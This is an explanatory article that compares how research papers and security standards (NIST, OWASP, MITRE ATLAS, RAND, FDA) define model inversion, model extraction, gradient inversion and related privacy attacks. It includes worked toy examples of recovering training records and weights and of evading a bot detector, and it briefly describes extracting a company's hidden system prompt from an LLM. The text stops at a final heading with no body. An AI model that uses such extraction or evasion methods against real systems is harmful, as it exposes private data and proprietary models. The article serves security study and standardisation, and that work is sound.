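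Prompt inversion can harm either a user or a company, and *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes both cases. A dishonest operator of the last computer in a shared system may see one answer and try to recover the user's prompt from it. The user may also be the attacker, sending many queries to a web service to recover the company's hidden system prompt. Researchers sometimes call this "prompt extraction". One of the methods that Suhail and colleagues compare with theirs comes from a 2024 paper whose title refers to both extraction and inversion, *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*.

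### Training examples from gradients

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without handing over their data. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Inference Attacks*. A central server sends the current model to each client, such as a hospital. The client calculates how each weight should change to fit its own data and uploads the results, known as gradients. The server averages the clients' gradients, updates the model and sends it out again.

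A dishonest server can inspect each client's update before averaging it with the others, while someone who downloads the finished model sees only the combined effect of everyone's data over many rounds of training.

A simple example shows how much one update can reveal. Suppose the model predicts a patient's drug dose as w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, where x1 is the patient's age and x2 is their weight in kilograms. Training minimises half the squared error. If e is the prediction minus the correct dose, the gradients are

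e·x1 for w1, e·x2 for w2, and e for b.

A hospital trains the model on one patient, who is 70 years old and weighs 80 kilograms, and the predicted dose is 2 milligrams too low. The hospital uploads −140, −160 and −2. The server divides the first two numbers by the third and gets the patient's age and weight, 70 and 80. Because the server also knows the model's weights, it can calculate the predicted dose and add 2 to find the correct one.

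Averaging gradients across patients gives some protection. If the hospital adds a second patient, aged 50 and weighing 60 kilograms, whose predicted dose is 1 milligram too high, the average gradients are −45, −50 and −0.5. Dividing the first two by the third now gives an age of 90 and a weight of 100 kilograms, which describes neither patient.

Attackers facing larger models and batches start with invented examples, calculate their gradients and adjust the examples until the gradients match the uploaded ones. Ye, Zhu and colleagues report in *Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning* (2022) that one such method, GradInversion, recovers a whole batch of images from averaged gradients. According to Dong and colleagues, gradient attacks have reached language models of 7 billion weights and texts of 512 tokens.

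Text models can also leak words without any search. They commonly keep a separate list of weights for each word, and only the words in a client's data produce nonzero gradients for those weights. As Wu and colleagues explain, the server can tell from the gradients which words the client used.

Shared training also lets an attacker check whether a particular record is in someone's data. This attack, called membership inference, doesn't recover the data itself. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Nasr and colleagues in which the attacker deliberately makes the model worse at predicting the record. If another participant has that record, their next updates quickly undo the damage. The attacker guessed correctly 76.7 percent of the time as an ordinary participant and 82.1 percent of the time as the server.

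Researchers disagree about whether gradient inversion is a kind of model inversion. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a separate attack because the attacker observes training gradients instead of a trained model. Ye and colleagues list GradInversion under model inversion, and Wu and colleagues use "model inversion" for an attack in which a federated learning server steals its clients' data. But gradient inversion can recover actual training records, whereas Zhou's team say model inversion usually recovers typical examples, single attributes or part of the training set.

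### Uses that are not attacks

Inversion was a research tool before it was a privacy attack. In 1990, Kindermann and Linden published a method for inverting neural networks by gradient descent, the kind of step-by-step search that Fredrikson's team later used to reconstruct faces. Suhail and colleagues cite it, along with a 1999 review by Jensen and colleagues, as work that used inversion to understand how networks operate. For example, a researcher might search for the image that a digit-recognition network would most confidently classify as a 3. If that image looks like noise, the network has learned something other than the shape of a 3.

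Zhou and colleagues say some of these earlier methods provided the basis for privacy attacks. Inversion by gradient descent can be confused with gradient inversion because the names are similar. It uses gradients to search for an input, while in gradient inversion the gradients are the evidence the attacker has obtained.

Even the full phrase "model inversion" has a harmless use. Kumar and Levine's *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization* (2020) is about finding high-scoring designs, such as new proteins, by learning to map a score back to a design. Suhail and colleagues nevertheless cite it as an example of attacks that reconstruct sensitive features.

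GAN inversion is a technique for editing photographs. The editor already has a picture and looks for the list of numbers z that makes an image generator reproduce it:

G(z) ≈ the photograph.

Changing z in the right direction can then make the generator produce a picture of the person smiling or looking older. The generative attacks on face recognition also search for a suitable z, but they have no photograph to match.

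### Conflicting definitions

Wu and colleagues examined more than 200 papers on inference attacks and listed cases in which researchers used the same names differently. The list includes membership inference and property inference. Property inference aims to learn something about a training set as a whole, such as its ratio of men to women, while attribute inference aims to learn something about one person.

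Some researchers use "model inversion" as a broad category. Parisot, Pejó and Spagnuelo include membership inference and property inference in it, while Hu and colleagues include attribute inference. Zhao and colleagues instead equate it with attribute inference, and two further papers combine the terms as "model inversion attribute inference". Usynin and colleagues equate it with reconstruction, meaning the recovery of whole records or images. Luo and colleagues use "feature inference" for what Wu's team call model inversion. Both describe a setting where organisations hold different facts about the same people, and one tries to work out the values held by another.

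The broad category makes sense if "inversion" means any reasoning from a model back to its data, since even learning that a record was in the training set reveals something about that data. But it doesn't fit definitions that require the attacker to reconstruct a record or image. Researchers also disagree about neighbouring terms. Ma and colleagues use "property inference" for both attribute and property inference, while He and colleagues call membership inference a special case of attribute inference.

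The abbreviation "MIA" adds to the confusion because it stands for membership inference attack in Wu's survey and model inversion attack in Zhou's. Wu and colleagues propose a new classification to settle the names, but they slip and use "MIAs" in a passage about model inversion.

"Input" can also mean either a training record or something a user submits later. Ye and colleagues define model inversion as reconstructing a model's "input data". Their main example is an X-ray that a hospital's model has processed for a patient, but their list of earlier attacks also includes ones on training data. Zhou and colleagues define model inversion in terms of training data, but their survey also covers attacks on activations and embeddings, where the victim may be a user whose data the model was not trained on.

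The table below sorts the meanings by the evidence an attacker or researcher starts with. It includes a rarer use of "inversion" for copying a model.

| Use of "inversion" | What is observed | What is recovered | Whose interest is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | a model's answers, most of one person's record and usually the true outcome | a missing feature | that person, whether or not the model learned from their record |
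| Making a class representative | a model and a class label, such as a name | a typical input, such as a face | the person or group that the class represents |
| Training-data reconstruction | a trained model, often with similar public data | training records, or images resembling them | people in the training data |
| Input inversion | activations passed between machines | the input that produced them | the user who submitted it |
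| Embedding inversion | a stored embedding | the original text | the text's author and anyone it describes |
| Prompt inversion | next-token probabilities or written answers | a hidden prompt | the user or company that wrote it |
| Gradient inversion | updates sent during training | the examples behind an update | the client and the people in its data |
| Membership inference, in the broad use | a model's response to a known record | whether the record was in the training data | the person it describes |
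| Property inference, in the broad use | a trained model | a fact about the whole training set | the data's owner, or a group in the data |
| Network inversion for research | a network and a chosen output | an input that produces the output | nobody |
| GAN inversion for editing | a photograph and an image generator | numbers that reproduce the photograph | nobody, in ordinary editing |
| Copying a model | a model's answers | its weights or behaviour | the model's owner |

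## How did "inversion" come to be used for copying a model?

Some guides and overviews use "model inversion" to mean querying a model and building a copy from its answers, which most researchers call model extraction. This usage goes back to at least 2019. One reason for it is a definition of inversion broad enough to include both copying a model and recovering its data. Another is probably that attackers can combine the two, since a copied model is easier to invert and the data recovered by inversion can help train a copy.

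### "Inversion by surrogate models"

O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, a 2019 article for people who build predictive models in business, has a section headed "Inversion by surrogate models". The section describes an attacker who collects many predictions from a company's model and trains a surrogate on them. The attacker can then use the surrogate to plan other attacks, such as finding inputs that fool the original or starting to reconstruct its training data.

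The article defines inversion as "getting unauthorized information out of your model", as opposed to putting information in. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans. An employee who alters the training records so that the model favours certain applicants is putting information in. A competitor who copies the model and someone who uses it to infer a customer's income are both taking information out. Both are inversion under this definition, whether the attacker wants the model or the data.

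The author may not have been following any established convention. The article's list of main references omits both papers in which Fredrikson's team introduced "model inversion", as well as the paper by Tramèr's team on extraction. Its proposed defences are mostly suited to preventing copying. They include extra authentication, slower responses to rapid queries, and training a surrogate of one's own model to see how much it reveals. The first two don't stop someone from inverting a model they have already downloaded.

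*Can Your Machine Learning Model Be Hacked?!*, a May 2019 blog post from the software company H2O.ai, uses nearly the same heading and appears to summarise the O'Reilly article. It adds a commercial motive, selling similar predictions at a lower price. H2O.ai also uses the term this way in a product that tests how easily someone could copy a customer's model. The product's guide, *Model inversion attack*, says the attack "aims to create a surrogate model that copies the original model". It uses "model stealing" only for one possible result, the exposure of a company's business logic.

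Patrick Hall, who wrote the O'Reilly article and was a senior director at H2O.ai, also used "inversion" in its usual sense. *Warning Signs*, a report he co-wrote in September 2019 (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019), defines inversion as using a model's outputs to recreate its training data, and extraction as using them to recreate the model itself.

### Overviews and a textbook

Academic writers have also classed copying a model as inversion. In *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021) discuss secure computer systems in which approved researchers analyse health records. Staff check everything that leaves these systems, so they need a way to judge whether a trained model is safe to release.

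Its section on "Model inversion attacks" begins with attribute inference and the warfarin study. It then describes an attacker who knows that a model is a logistic regression and solves equations for its weights, as in the clinic example, and another who wants only to copy the model's behaviour and trains a new model on the original's answers. The heading covers all three attacks, and the section doesn't mention extraction as a separate attack.

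*Winning the Battle for Secure ML* (Maaroof, 2025), an open textbook, treats copying a model as the main meaning of "model inversion". Its glossary describes model inversion as an attack in which someone "tries to steal the developed ML model by replicating its underlying behaviour". This wording comes almost unchanged from an openly licensed review article that the book credits.

In the eCampusOntario book, the chapter *Adversarial Attack Types* uses "inversion" both for stealing a model and for recovering its data. It opens with a diagram from a 2021 conference talk that shows stealing and inversion as separate attacks. The text below defines inversion as stealing a model, but the diagram beside that definition shows an attacker reconstructing the original data. As an example, the chapter cites work by Usynin and colleagues, who, according to Wu's survey of inference attacks, use "model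 inversion" to mean recovering data.

The use of "inversion" to mean copying a model is probably uncommon, though there seems to be no published count. Two surveys of model inversion, by Zhou and colleagues and *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), define it as recovering private information about training data. Some of the examples of the copying sense are also not independent of each other. H2O.ai's blog post is apparently by the same author as the O'Reilly article, and the textbook takes its definition from the review. All of these examples, including the KAIST slides that list "Weight Stealing" under inversion, are overviews or guides, and none introduces a new attack.

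### Inverse problems

In geophysics and statistics, "inversion" often means recovering a model's parameters. A forward problem uses the parameters to predict what an observer will measure, while an inverse problem uses the measurements to infer the parameters. A standard textbook by the physicist Albert Tarantola is titled *Inverse Problem Theory and Methods for Model Parameter Estimation* (2005).

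For example, a geophysicist may want to know how fast sound travels through two kinds of rock deep underground. One wave crosses 3 kilometres of granite and 1 kilometre of clay in 1.1 seconds. Another crosses 1 kilometre of each in 0.7 seconds. If a kilometre of granite takes g seconds and a kilometre of clay takes c seconds, then

3g + c = 1.1 and g + c = 0.7.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2g = 0.4, so g = 0.2 and c = 0.5. Sound therefore travels at 5 kilometres per second in the granite and 2 in the clay.

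An attacker solves the same kind of equations to recover the clinic's weights. The distances correspond to the patients' features, the travel times to the log-odds, and g and c to the weights. In geophysics, different descriptions of the ground can fit the same measurements, just as different weights can give the same answers.

Someone with this background could reasonably call weight recovery "model inversion", because geophysicists invert measurements to obtain a model. Privacy researchers instead use the term for recovering data from a model. The geophysicist's meaning is too broad for computer security, though, because it would also cover ordinary training, which finds the parameters that best fit a set of observations.

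This explanation for the overlap is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. None of the guides and overviews that use "inversion" for copying justifies the name by referring to inverse problems. The O'Reilly article says its author drew on work about machine learning security, network intrusion, viruses and spam filters. The explanation also fits weight recovery better than behaviour copying, but the O'Reilly article, H2O.ai and Maaroof all describe behaviour copying.

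### Copying a model in order to invert it

An attacker who wants training data may copy the model first. In the best-known demonstration, Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face-recognition model and then inverted their copy. An attacker who has the weights can calculate each step of Fredrikson's search for a face. Without them, the attacker must send queries to estimate the effect of changing each of the image's 10,304 pixels, and must wait for the answers before choosing the next image.

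Tramèr's team sent all their queries without waiting for answers. They used one query for every ten weights, too few to determine the weights exactly, but a numerical search found a copy whose probabilities differed from the original's by only about one part in a thousand. The faces they reconstructed from the copy looked the same as those from the original.

| | Inverting the original through queries | Copying the model, then inverting the copy |
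|---|---|---|
| Queries for one face | about 20,600 | 41,216 |
| Queries for all 40 faces | about 800,000 | 41,216 |
| Time for one face | 24 minutes | 10 to 11 hours |
| Time for all 40 faces | 16 hours | 10 to 11 hours |

The times for direct inversion are estimates that assume 70 milliseconds per query. Copying the model took 10 hours of computation, and the queries would have added less than an hour. Each inversion of the copy took only seconds.

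Inverting the original model directly takes fewer queries if the attacker wants only one or two faces. Copying it first takes fewer queries for three or more, but saves time only for more than about 25.

Tramèr and colleagues call copying a model "extraction" and recovering its data "inversion", and describe extraction as a possible "stepping stone" to attacks on privacy. Wang and Luan also say that extraction can enable inversion, but put the two in different categories.

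Other writers treat copying a model and recovering its training data as steps in a single attack. O'Reilly includes reconstructing training data among the uses of a surrogate. H2O.ai's guide says that a surrogate can reveal sensitive information based on the training data, or serve as the first stage of membership inference. In eCampusOntario's description of model inversion, the attacker extracts a representation of the model and can then regenerate its training data. All three use "inversion", which usually refers to recovering the data, for copying the model as well.

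These passages are good evidence that chaining the attacks contributed to the overlap, though none of the writers gives this as a reason for choosing the word. The passages don't show that the face experiment itself caused the overlap. Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues cite the paper by Tramèr's team as an example of extraction, even though they describe extraction as a threat to privacy.

### Inverting a model in order to copy it

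Inversion can also come before extraction. To copy a model by imitation, an attacker needs inputs to send it, and inputs that resemble its training data tend to work best. The attacker usually lacks that data but can try to reconstruct something similar by inversion.

*InverseNet* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed such an attack. The attacker sees only the labels the target returns. They first query the target with a varied selection of public images and train a rough copy on the answers. They then use this copy to choose images far from the boundary between two labels, and query the target with those.

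Next, the attacker trains a second network to reconstruct images from the target's answers. If the target has five classes, giving this network the list (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) produces an average image of the second class. The attacker makes variations of each average image, for example by rotating or blurring it. The attacker then sends these variations to the target and retrains the copy on the answers.

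With 10,000 queries, the copies agreed with their targets on 93.2 percent of test images of handwritten digits, 86.1 percent of traffic signs and 75.4 percent of a set of small colour photographs. A copy of Alibaba's commercial pornography-detection service reached 80.53 percent agreement after 5,000 queries. The attack did better than three earlier methods at every number of queries tested.

Gong and colleagues attribute this advantage over two of the earlier methods to the inverted images, but their own tests suggest that the last step contributed little. They varied the number of queries in one step at a time and kept the other two at 4,000. The table gives the results for traffic signs.

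| What the attacker used the queries for | Agreement with 1,000 queries | Agreement with 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Training the first copy on public images | 72.4% | 75.18% |
| Training the network that inverts the answers | 67.46% | 75.18% |
| Labelling the inverted images | 75.59% | 75.18% |

More queries for the inversion network helped considerably, but 1,000 inverted images were as useful as 4,000. Leaving out the queries with inverted images reduced agreement by only about 2 percent.

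Developers also use inversion to copy models. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin et al., 2020) introduced DeepInversion, which generates images from a trained classifier so that a developer can train a student model without the original data. Many classifiers store the average and variance of the values that passed through each layer during training. DeepInversion starts with random noise and adjusts it until the classifier confidently recognises the intended object and the values inside its layers match the stored statistics. The method needs the classifier's weights, so its user already has the model and is usually trying to make a smaller version, not steal it.

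Both papers keep the names distinct. Gong's team call their attack model extraction and say it uses inversion techniques, while Yin's team use "inversion" for generating the images and "distillation" for training the student. Neither paper could have inspired the O'Reilly article, because the DeepInversion paper first appeared only in December 2019. They may have encouraged the overlap between the names later, but there is no direct evidence of this.

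There is better evidence that researchers have come to measure the success of inversion and copying in the same way. In their 2026 survey, Wang and Luan run a series of attacks on a classifier that sorts medical images into nine kinds of tissue. In the extraction stage, they query the classifier with unrelated images and train a copy on its answers. In the inversion stage, they reconstruct typical inputs from a model and train a student on them. They score each stage by the accuracy of the model it trains.

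| Stage | Accuracy of the model under attack | Accuracy of the newly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, using labels only | 85.72% | 36.32% |
| Inversion | 36.32% | 20.18% |

Because the figures match, the inversion stage appears to have attacked the stolen copy, although Wang and Luan describe its target as the victim model. (Their text also gives the copy's accuracy as 40.15 percent, not the 36.32 percent in their table.) They say the inversion stage follows a 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues on speeding up distillation without the original data.

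The student's accuracy shows how useful the reconstructed images are for training, but it is a poor measure of how much private information they reveal. An attacker who recovered one patient's image perfectly would have too little data to train a good student. Inputs can also be useful for training without resembling any real data. Krishna and Papernot, for example, copied a language model using random words.

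The same survey classifies a very similar procedure as extraction. In an attack called MAZE, a generator creates images, the target labels them, and the attacker trains a copy on the results. The survey reports that one such copy classified 89.85 percent of test photographs correctly, compared with 92.26 percent for its target. A copy's accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether the attacker used inversion or extraction.

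## Do standards and security guides define the terms alike?

Government agencies and security organisations define model extraction and model inversion differently, sometimes within a single document, even though they publish definitions partly to standardise the terms. Most agree that extraction targets the model, though some mean its weights and others only its behaviour. They agree less about inversion, which can mean recovering training data, generating typical examples of a class or finding out what a user typed. One guide uses it for getting bots past a detector.

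### NIST's definitions since 2019

Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) drew on more than a dozen earlier papers to draft a vocabulary for NIST, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. They group extraction, inversion and membership inference as "oracle attacks", in which an attacker sends inputs to a model, observes the outputs and infers something about the model or its data. In an extraction attack, the attacker learns the model's parameters or structure. They describe inversion differently in different parts of the draft.

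| Part of the draft | What an inversion attack recovers |
|---|---|
| Attack techniques | data used to train the model |
| Consequences of attacks | missing data, using partly known inputs |
| Glossary | training data and other sensitive data, using the model and auxiliary data |

The 2014 warfarin attack shows why the wording matters. If an attacker infers the genetic marker of a patient whose record was never in the training data, the attacker has recovered missing data from a partly known input but hasn't reconstructed any training data. This counts as inversion in the draft's account of consequences but not in its account of techniques. The glossary's "other sensitive data" also covers it, along with almost anything else an attacker might want to know. The glossary cites only one source for this entry, a 2018 survey by Papernot and three colleagues.

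The draft is also inconsistent about who can suffer a privacy violation. In the main text, the victims can be people whose data the model has processed, even if that data was not used to train it. The glossary mentions only people in the training data. Researchers disagree on the same point when they argue over whether attribute inference is a privacy attack.

Unusually, Tabassi and colleagues' draft has a clearer name for weight recovery than for behaviour copying. They list two threats to a model's confidentiality: an "extraction attack", which reveals its architecture or parameters, and an "oracle attack", which lets the attacker build a substitute model. But they classify extraction as a kind of oracle attack, so their only term for behaviour copying also covers extraction.

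NIST withdrew the 2019 draft in March 2023 and replaced it with the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The 2023 edition, which came out in January 2024, and the March 2025 edition describe inversion in almost the same words. Vassilev and colleagues write that inversion reconstructs class representatives and "cannot directly reconstruct the training data of the model". They use "data reconstruction" for recovering actual records and "attribute inference" for inferring a missing feature. NIST therefore now uses other names for the attacks that the draft described as inversion, and uses "model inversion" for a result that the draft's definitions didn't mention.

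Both editions' glossaries define model extraction, but neither has an entry for model inversion. In the 2023 edition, Vassilev and colleagues define model extraction as an attack "to extract model architecture and parameters". The 2025 edition refers to "details of the model architecture and/or parameters". The newer wording better fits attacks that recover only part of a model, such as the one that revealed the hidden dimension and last layer of OpenAI's models.

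The 2023 glossary also has an entry for plain "extraction", which means getting a generative model to output its training data. A reader who shortened "model extraction" to "extraction" would have found the definition of a different attack. The 2025 edition renames this entry "training data extraction".

Even the newer definition of model extraction doesn't fit everything the authors discuss under that heading. The main text describes an attacker who submits queries, but the authors also include attacks that measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions. They include Rowhammer too, in which a program running on the same computer disturbs the memory to learn about secrets stored there. The glossary definition covers these physical attacks but excludes a surrogate that acts like the target without revealing its architecture or weights.

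### Can extraction be impossible if attackers can compute the weights?

In the 2025 edition of the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues write that Jagielski's team showed exact extraction is impossible. In the next paragraph, they write that an attacker can compute a model's weights algebraically. The 2023 edition contains the same two statements. Both can be true, but they need qualifications that NIST leaves out.

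For a ReLU network, exact extraction is impossible because the outputs don't reveal the original scale and order of the weights, but an attacker can still compute weights that produce the same function.

Some kinds of model can be extracted exactly. Three sufficiently precise answers from the clinic's logistic regression uniquely determine its weights as 2, −1 and 0.5. Vassilev and colleagues mention logistic regression among the models that Tramèr's team stole, but in the next sentence they call exact extraction of machine learning models impossible, without qualification.

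NIST then says that an attacker can instead build a "functionally equivalent" model, which it describes as different from the original model but similar in performance. This is looser than the original definition from Jagielski and colleagues, which requires the same output for every input. A copy that is right as often as its target but makes different mistakes would fit NIST's description without meeting the original definition.

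NIST then states that extracting even a functionally equivalent model is "computationally prohibitive (NP-hard)". But Jagielski's team proved worst-case hardness for a different task, checking whether two known networks are equivalent. The same team recovered small trained networks almost perfectly.

A reader who stops at "impossible" could conclude that a model's weights are safe as long as nobody steals the file. NIST's description of algebraic attacks contradicts this, but readers can't reconcile the two passages unless they already know about rescaled and reordered units.

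### Training data or a user's input?

The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Four of the five people who wrote NIST's 2019 draft worked at MITRE. The certification company HITRUST publishes a security reference whose entry on *model inversion* gives definitions from ATLAS, NIST and the AI Exchange, a guide by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP).

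ATLAS defines inversion as reconstructing training data by exploiting the confidence scores that a model returns. This is broader than NIST's meaning because it includes reconstructing training data, which NIST says inversion cannot do directly, but narrower because it requires confidence scores. Read strictly, the ATLAS definition would exclude the attack by Kahla and colleagues, which needs only labels.

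The AI Exchange treats "model inversion" and "data reconstruction" as synonyms, while NIST keeps them apart. In the AI Exchange's definition, the attacker reconstructs part of the training set by adjusting an input to maximize the model's confidence. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used this kind of search to generate faces, but it produces a representative of a class rather than actual training data. The definition therefore combines one attack's method with another attack's result.

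HITRUST lists the three definitions without commenting on the conflict. Its paraphrase of NIST adds another ambiguity. The paraphrase contrasts generating similar data with directly reconstructing the data, and calls direct reconstruction "extraction", a word NIST doesn't use in that passage.

The research organisation RAND gives inversion another meaning. Its *Input Extraction* says that input extraction attacks are "also known as model inversion attacks" and reveal what users provide while using a model, such as text, photographs, audio or biological results. RAND uses "data extraction" for a separate attack. Qu, Morris and others also use "inversion" in their research for recovering users' prompts. A hospital that read both guides would learn from NIST that inversion might produce a typical face from a training set, and from RAND that it might reveal an image a doctor had just uploaded.

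RAND doesn't keep to its own definition when describing what attackers want. It adds that they may reverse-engineer a model's decisions to clone it or get around its security features, and it lists exposing that someone took part in a dataset among the possible harms. Cloning a model, usually called model extraction, doesn't reveal a user's input, and neither does revealing that a person's record was in the training data, which is membership inference.

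RAND's *Model Extraction* describes an attacker who collects a model's answers and trains a surrogate to duplicate its functionality, but it doesn't mention weights. RAND rates the difficulty of extraction as low to moderate, and that of inversion as moderate to high. The extraction rating is plausible for copying a model's behaviour but not for recovering its weights, since researchers have recovered only the last layer of commercial language models from their outputs. A developer who understood "model extraction" in NIST's sense would conclude from RAND's rating that recovering weights is easier than it is.

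### A bot detector under "model inversion"

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, also lists ten threats to machine learning. A draft of this *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (OWASP, 2023) defines model inversion as an attack in which someone "reverse-engineers the model to extract information from it". Read literally, this covers recovering a model's weights and copying its behaviour as well as attacks on data. The two example scenarios make the definition less clear.

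In one scenario, an attacker submits photographs of people to a company's face-recognition model and recovers personal information such as their names, addresses or social security numbers. Fredrikson's attack did the reverse, recovering a face from a name. A face-recognition model is normally meant to return a name for a face, and it would return an address only if its owner had linked addresses to its outputs. The entry's risk table adds another meaning, that the attack can expose information about the input data.

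In the other scenario, an advertiser uses bots to click on adverts. The advertising platform has a model that detects bots, so the advertiser trains their own detector, uses it to "invert the predictions" of the platform's model, and makes the bots look human.

An invented example shows what the advertiser would gain. Suppose the platform calculates

z = p − 2m − 6,

where p is the number of pages a visitor opens per minute and m is the number of mouse movements per page, and blocks anyone whose z is positive.

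| Bot's behaviour | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pages a minute, no mouse movements | 20 − 0 − 6 = 14 | blocked |
| 10 pages a minute, no mouse movements | 10 − 0 − 6 = 4 | blocked |
| 10 pages a minute, three mouse movements per page | 10 − 6 − 6 = −2 | allowed |

With a good copy of this rule, the advertiser can test all three bots in private and send only the last one to the platform. The advertiser has learned how to fool the detector, but nothing about anyone in its training data or any other visitor.

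OWASP doesn't explain how the advertiser trains the second detector. If they train it on the platform's answers, they are copying the platform's behaviour and then using the copy for evasion, which means disguising inputs so that a model misclassifies them. If they train it on their own examples of bots and people, they may not be extracting anything, only practising evasion on a substitute. The scenario would fit better under the first threat on OWASP's list, "input manipulation", which includes an example of disguising network traffic to get past an intrusion detector.

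The same list defines "model theft" as gaining access to a model's parameters. The entry's example involves taking apart the program's code or obtaining the training data and algorithm, not sending queries. Most of the suggested defences, such as encryption and two-factor authentication, protect files and accounts. Limiting access to a model's predictions, which would make it harder both to recover weights and to copy behaviour, appears under inversion instead. Someone worried about weight recovery through queries would therefore find more relevant advice in the inversion entry.

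The draft is weak evidence that security specialists have agreed on a broader meaning of inversion. OWASP warns that the document changes frequently, and some of its other definitions are also unusual. For example, it defines membership inference as an attack in which someone manipulates the training data, although the attacker normally only needs to query a trained model. Still, a Japanese version, *ML03:2023 モデル反転攻撃 (Model Inversion Attack)*, repeats both of the English draft's examples, including the bot scenario.

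OWASP's AI Exchange classifies attacks more carefully, by where and when they happen. An older version of OWASP's guide lists model theft in three places, including theft through use of the model and theft of the parameters from a live system. This distinguishes theft by a customer's queries from theft by a break-in, but not recovering a model's weights from copying its behaviour. OWASP's *Threats through use* uses "oracle attack" to mean experimenting with a model to prepare an attack, including evasion, whereas NIST's 2019 draft treated oracle attacks and evasion as separate categories.

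The AI Exchange may have a lasting influence on the vocabulary. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the Exchange's contributors supplied 70 pages to prEN 18282, a draft European standard related to the EU's AI Act, and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security. If the standards committees adopt the Exchange's wording for inversion, "model inversion" and "data reconstruction" will be synonyms in those standards but different attacks in NIST's taxonomy. NIST describes its guidance as voluntary, so the guidance cannot impose a single usage.

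### Joint categories in government guidance

Some government documents group the two attacks. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, used a single category, "model inversion/stealing", in its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI. The slash could join two names for the same attack or the names of two different attacks. The FDA marked the draft "Not for Implementation", and its recommendations are not binding.

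Elsewhere in the same draft, the FDA advises manufacturers that they may need to define their terms explicitly, because a column labelled "sex" can contain sex at birth in one organisation's data and self-reported sex in another's. The term "model inversion" is similarly ambiguous, with more possible meanings.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers submit a risk-management file that assesses each device's risks and explains the controls for them. For a dosing model like the clinic's, recovering the weights harms the manufacturer's business, while a patient is harmed when someone infers their genetic marker. A manufacturer would need to assess these risks separately even if the guidance puts them in the same category.

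The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure in April 2024, with a single category for "model inversion and extraction". The "and" indicates that these are two attacks. The guidelines list "loss of data" as a separate category, so it may be unclear which category covers an attack that recovers training records.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with agencies from ten other countries, including the American CISA, FBI and NSA. Under "model stealing attack", the guide describes a competitor who queries an insurance company's model until they can build an approximate replica. The same section discusses prompts that make generative models reveal their training data. The section's case study is a 2023 experiment in which researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever and obtained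 memorised text, including personal information.

HITRUST's entry says this section "discusses model inversion", although the section never uses the term. HITRUST also says that inversion applies to predictive models rather than generative ones. ChatGPT is generative, so by HITRUST's own description the example is not inversion.

The Australian guidance also uses "model theft", but for a different risk. It recommends multi-factor authentication and tighter control of privileged accounts to prevent theft. These measures protect the model's files and internal systems, but they would not stop a competitor with an ordinary customer account from querying the model. Readers would have to notice for themselves that "stealing" and "theft" refer to different attacks here.

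HITRUST's index also shows where other standards bodies discuss inversion. ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020, an international technical report on trustworthy AI, covers it under "Model query", among privacy threats specific to AI. ETSI, a European standards body, covers it under deployment in a 2022 document on AI threats. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, put it under "Oracle" in 2021, using the umbrella term from NIST's 2019 draft. These headings describe how or when an attacker acts rather than what the attacker obtains.

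Companies' guides also vary. The software company Databricks lists model inversion twice, as a risk in managing models and as a risk in answering users' requests. The closest entry in the security company StackAware's reference is "Training data extraction".

This table compares the main documents. The last column gives the name that would cover weight recovery, even where a document doesn't describe it separately.

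| Document | Date | What inversion recovers | Name covering weight recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabassi and colleagues, NIST draft | October 2019; withdrawn 2023 | training data, missing data or other sensitive data | extraction |
| OWASP, Top 10 draft | 2023 | any information from the model | model theft; also inversion, read literally |
| Vassilev and colleagues, NIST | January 2024 | class representatives | model extraction |
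| Australian Cyber Security Centre | January 2024 | doesn't use the term | none; "model stealing" means making an approximate replica |
| DHS guidelines | April 2024 | shares a category with extraction | probably extraction |
| MITRE ATLAS | 2024 | training data | none in its definition of inversion |
| OWASP AI Exchange | 2024 | part of the training set | model theft |
| FDA draft | January 2025 | shares a category with stealing | probably stealing |
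| Vassilev and colleagues, NIST | March 2025 | class representatives | model extraction |
| RAND | undated | users' inputs | none; "model extraction" means copying functionality |

### Do broad categories suit non-specialists?

The agencies could reasonably reply that many of their readers don't need these distinctions. The Australian guidance is for executives, analysts and marketers as well as programmers, and an explanation of class representatives would probably confuse most of them. Many of the attacks start with queries, so some precautions help against several of them. An executive can decide to restrict access to a model and log its use without knowing whether an attacker would want the model's weights or patient records.

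A broad category can also be precise. NIST defined "oracle attack" and listed three separately named attacks under it. The 2025 taxonomy has an even wider category, "privacy compromise", which covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, architecture or training data, and to private documents that the model consults. Readers can use the general term unless they need to distinguish between specific attacks.

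The heading "Model inversion/stealing" joins two specific names without providing a general one. A newcomer could easily take "inversion" to be a technical word for stealing, which is how H2O.ai's product guide and Maaroof's textbook use it. A heading such as "attacks that reveal information through a model's outputs" would be just as broad without suggesting that the two words are synonyms.

The argument for simplicity is also weaker when readers must act on each risk separately. The FDA's draft is for manufacturers preparing technical submissions, who already have to describe their data, test results and risk controls in detail. Two sentences distinguishing the attacks would add little to their work.

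The Australian guidance distinguishes the two risks without using the technical terms "model inversion" or "model extraction". Under the single heading "model stealing attack", it explains that replicas threaten a company's investment and that leaked training data threatens both privacy and intellectual property. A marketer could understand both risks from those paragraphs, even though the heading describes only the first.

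## What goes wrong when the names are mixed, and what naming practice helps?

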